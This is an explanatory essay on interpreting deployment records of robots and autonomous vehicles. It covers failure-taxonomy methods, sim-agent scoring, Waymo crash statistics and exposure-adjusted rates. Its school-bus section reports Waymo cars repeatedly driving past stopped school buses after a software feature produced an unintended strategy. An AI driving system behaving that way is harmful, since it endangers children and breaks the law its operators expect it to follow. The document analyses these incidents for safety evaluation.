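Robots and vehicles in daily use encounter conditions that no experimenter chose, and a large fleet is used enough for rare events to happen repeatedly. Records of this use include sensor logs, videos, crash reports and complaints.

Records from deployed robots and vehicles are harder to interpret than test results. Nobody can repeat the same events on a real street with one thing changed, and the software, the season and the routes may all change in the same month. A log may contain only the events that triggered an alarm or a complaint. It also doesn't show what would have happened otherwise, for example if a person had been driving.

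### Grouping failures by their cause

A fleet may record thousands of failures, too many for people to watch. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) use language models to sort such recordings by kind of failure, without giving the models a list of kinds beforehand.

The method requires the time of each failure. It keeps the image from that moment, then works backwards and forwards through the recording, keeping another image only when it differs enough from the last one kept. A vision-language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) describes the scene and suggests a cause. A second model (o4-mini) reads all the explanations and groups them. Because the groups depend on the wording of the prompt, Gupta and colleagues repeat this step with several wordings and have the model merge the results. The model then assigns each failure to the groups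 that fit it and marks failures that fit none as outliers.

This method can group two crashes with the same cause even if the streets look nothing alike, unlike Behavior Graphs, which group stretches of movement. The grouping depends on the suggested causes being right, so Gupta and colleagues checked them on kitchen robots' failures that experts had already explained. A language model judged that the suggested cause agreed with the experts' in 76% of 100 simulated videos, but in only 17 of 30 videos of a real robot arm. The merged list still covered all eight of the experts' kinds of failure, so the list seems more reliable than the number of failures counted for each kind.

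The real driving data consist of 1,500 dashcam videos of collisions and near misses. The videos show human drivers because no public collection of self-driving cars' failures was available. The groups of incidents included rear-end collisions, failures to give way at junctions, unsafe lane changes, and rarer ones such as poor visibility. These groups broadly match a list that the US Department of Transportation drew up from crash research.

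The groups also helped a language model predict crashes from video. Its F1 score on 200 test videos was 71.4% with the list of groups in its prompt and 54.1% without the list. It detected failures an average of 0.61 seconds ahead, about the time a car at 50 km/h takes to travel 8 metres.

In the indoor navigation experiment, a simulated wheeled robot used its camera to drive through a virtual office. Its collisions fell into groups, such as those involving thin protruding objects, featureless walls or misjudged narrow gaps. When Gupta and colleagues added 40,000 training samples from places with these features, the failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. Adding the same number from all over the building reduced it only to 34%. This is good evidence that the groups were useful, though only in a simulator. Despite the paper's title, none of its three sets of recordings comes from robots or self-driving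 cars in everyday service.

### Shares of failures are not failure rates

Gupta and colleagues report each group's share of the recorded failures. That share doesn't show how often the robot fails in each situation. Suppose an office robot has 100 collisions, 80 in narrow gaps and 20 with glass doors. If it went through narrow gaps 8,000 times and came to glass doors 40 times, it collided on 1% of its trips through gaps and at half of its encounters with glass doors. The collision videos alone can't give these rates, because they leave out the times the robot didn't hit anything.

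Working on the gaps first would still prevent the most collisions in this office. But the robot would do very badly in a building full of glass doors, and engineers couldn't learn this from its collision videos alone. Shares can also change misleadingly after an update. If the engineers halve the collisions in gaps, the glass doors' share rises from 20% to 33%, although the robot has become no worse at glass doors.

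### Scoring simulated drivers by what people did

Developers of a self-driving car often want to know how other drivers would have reacted if it had braked earlier. Recordings of ordinary driving can help, but replaying them doesn't answer the question, because the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the self-driving car does, and may drive into it. Montali and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, point out that replayed drivers therefore seem far more aggressive than real ones. Entrants in their contest try to build simulated road users that react, and whose behaviour matches the full distribution of human behaviour.

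Each simulator starts from a recorded scene and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds, with up to 128 road users. The scorer builds a histogram of each feature from the 32 versions, then looks up the value from the recording, $x$. Its score is the negative log-likelihood:

$$-\log \hat p(x), \qquad \hat p(x) \approx \frac{\text{number of versions in the same bin as } x}{32}.$$

Suppose a recorded car was moving at 8 metres per second two seconds into the scene. If 16 of the 32 versions have the car at about that speed, the score is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. If only two do, the score is 2.77, which is worse.

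A simulator can't do well on this score, where lower is better, by always choosing the most common behaviour. Suppose 70% of drivers stop at a certain amber light and 30% drive on. A simulator with the same mix scores 0.61 on average. One that stops half the time scores 0.69, and one that stops 95% of the time scores 0.93.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) lists nine features in three groups. The kinematic features include speed and acceleration, the interaction features include collisions and distance to the nearest object, and the map features concern road edges and lanes. *ECoSim* (2026) describes the overall score, called the meta-score, as a weighted average of the nine features, with extra weight on collisions. Papers usually report it as a likelihood, so higher is better.

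Scoring the features separately makes the results easier to interpret, but it doesn't measure how they are related. Suppose real drivers slow down when they pass close to a cyclist. A simulator could pair high speeds with small distances and still match the real histograms of speed and distance. The example of the two forks has the same problem, with turns instead of features.

### Why realism is not safety

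People speed and follow too closely, so a simulated driver who never did either would be less realistic. A developer wants these habits in the other cars in a simulation, but not in the car under test.

The collision feature is also less strict than it looks. If a simulated car crashes in one of its 32 versions and the real driver didn't crash, the recorded outcome still has a likelihood of 31/32, or 0.97. But the 32 eight-second versions total only about four minutes of driving, and a car that crashed every four minutes would be very dangerous.

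In the 2026 paper *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, the model with the highest meta-score, 0.755, had learned from 52 days of human driving. Models that learned mostly by driving among copies of themselves, with a little human data, scored 0.725 but collided less often and completed more of their journeys.

The official scorer also covers only selected road users in each scene, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds the rates of abnormal events among all moving road users. These rates are a useful supplement to the meta-score for judging safety.

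### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, the self-driving company that Alphabet owns, publishes an unusually full record of its cars' crashes. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
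| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

People report a smaller share of their crashes than Waymo does, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo also weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for the time of day.

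The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million miles, the driverless cars had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. That rate is 68% below the human one, and the injury crash rate is 81% below, close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, Texas, the rate was 4% above the human one, but the sample was small. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because companies have to report crashes but not miles, and the others don't publish their mileage.

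All this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than people do on the same streets, but it doesn't show how the cars behave in any one situation.

### Driving past stopped school buses

Drivers throughout the United States must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around it near children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only this incident, which the agency learned of from a media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been others.

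The Austin school district checked the footage from its buses after hearing about Atlanta and found incidents there too. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes a district official who said that bus drivers hadn't reported any of them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (10 December 2025) explains why its cars sometimes failed to stay stopped for school buses. The software included a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. After an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, it sometimes wrongly calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on. This is a clear example of an unintended strategy, since a feature meant to keep the car out of the way led it to break the law.

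The recall covered 3,067 of Waymo's driving systems, and the company installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The report mentions 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo cars passed school buses in Austin at least three more times after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025).

One later case had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, reports that the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. This incident would look like the earlier ones in a record that showed only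 the car's path, but correcting the software's predictions wouldn't have prevented it.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents isn't public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is somewhat reassuring, but a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, and most schools close for the summer.

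### Why the crash rate missed it

Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the car. None of these passings led to a collision, so they don't count toward any of its crash rates.

Even if the passings had caused a few crashes, they might not have noticeably changed the total. Waymo's comparison pools many versions of the software, and the faulty one was in wide use for about nine weeks. At the rate NHTSA gives, the cars drove roughly 18 million miles in that time, about 7% of the miles in the comparison.

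In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman says that when a television station asked Waymo about one of the violations, the company replied that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human drivers. A low crash rate is good evidence that the cars are safe overall, but it doesn't show how they behave around school buses. The lack of collisions is also weak evidence, because after 20 passings without one, the chance of a collision per passing could still be as high as 14%.

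### The same number of incidents, different rates

To turn incidents into a rate, one has to divide by exposure, the number of opportunities for the incident to happen. Miles are the usual measure, but a car can pass a stopped school bus only when it meets one. In this invented example, a fleet has 20 passings in each of two periods:

| | Autumn | Spring and summer |
|---|---|---|
| Passings | 20 | 20 |
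| Miles driven | 4 million | 16 million |
| Stopped school buses met | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Passings per million miles | 5 | 1.25 |
| Passings per 1,000 stopped buses | 2 | 2.5 |

The rate per mile falls by three quarters, while the rate per stopped bus rises by a quarter. The rate per mile falls only because the fleet drove more miles during the school holidays, so the rate per stopped bus is the better measure of how the car behaves around buses.

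NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the correction has the same difficulty. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and the new inquiry began almost 51 weeks after that. If just over half the incidents came after the correction, the weekly rate fell by about 80%. If nine tenths did, it rose by about 60%. Both would count as "a majority". Waymo's mileage also grew. In Austin its cars had driven 10.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to Waymo, and they drove almost as many again in the next six months. The finding therefore shows that the passings continued, but not whether they became more or less frequent.

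Comparisons with human drivers need the same care. School Bus Fleet notes that human drivers account for most of the thousands of illegal passings in Austin, but they also drive nearly all the cars. School Transportation News compares rates per vehicle instead. About one in 263 ordinary vehicles in the area had passed a bus illegally, while a fleet of just over 100 Waymo cars had 25 passings, or about one for every four cars. Waymo's rate per vehicle was therefore about 65 times higher. But a robotaxi is on the road for most of the day. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles imply about 1,000 miles a week for each, several times what a private car usually covers. The ratio per mile would therefore be much lower than 65, and the ratio per stopped bus could be higher or lower than the ratio per mile.

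In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The only figure Waymo seems to have made public is a vague one from its chief safety officer, who referred to "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and expressed confidence that the cars do better than human drivers (Education Week, 2026). If there were 3,000 encounters a week for nine weeks, the roughly 25 passings documented in Austin and Atlanta during the autumn would be about one per 1,000 encounters. The true rate could be higher, since other districts may not have checked their footage.

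Checking the claim about human drivers would require the same rate for them. A school district could estimate it from its bus cameras by randomly sampling stops and counting both the cars that waited and the cars that passed.
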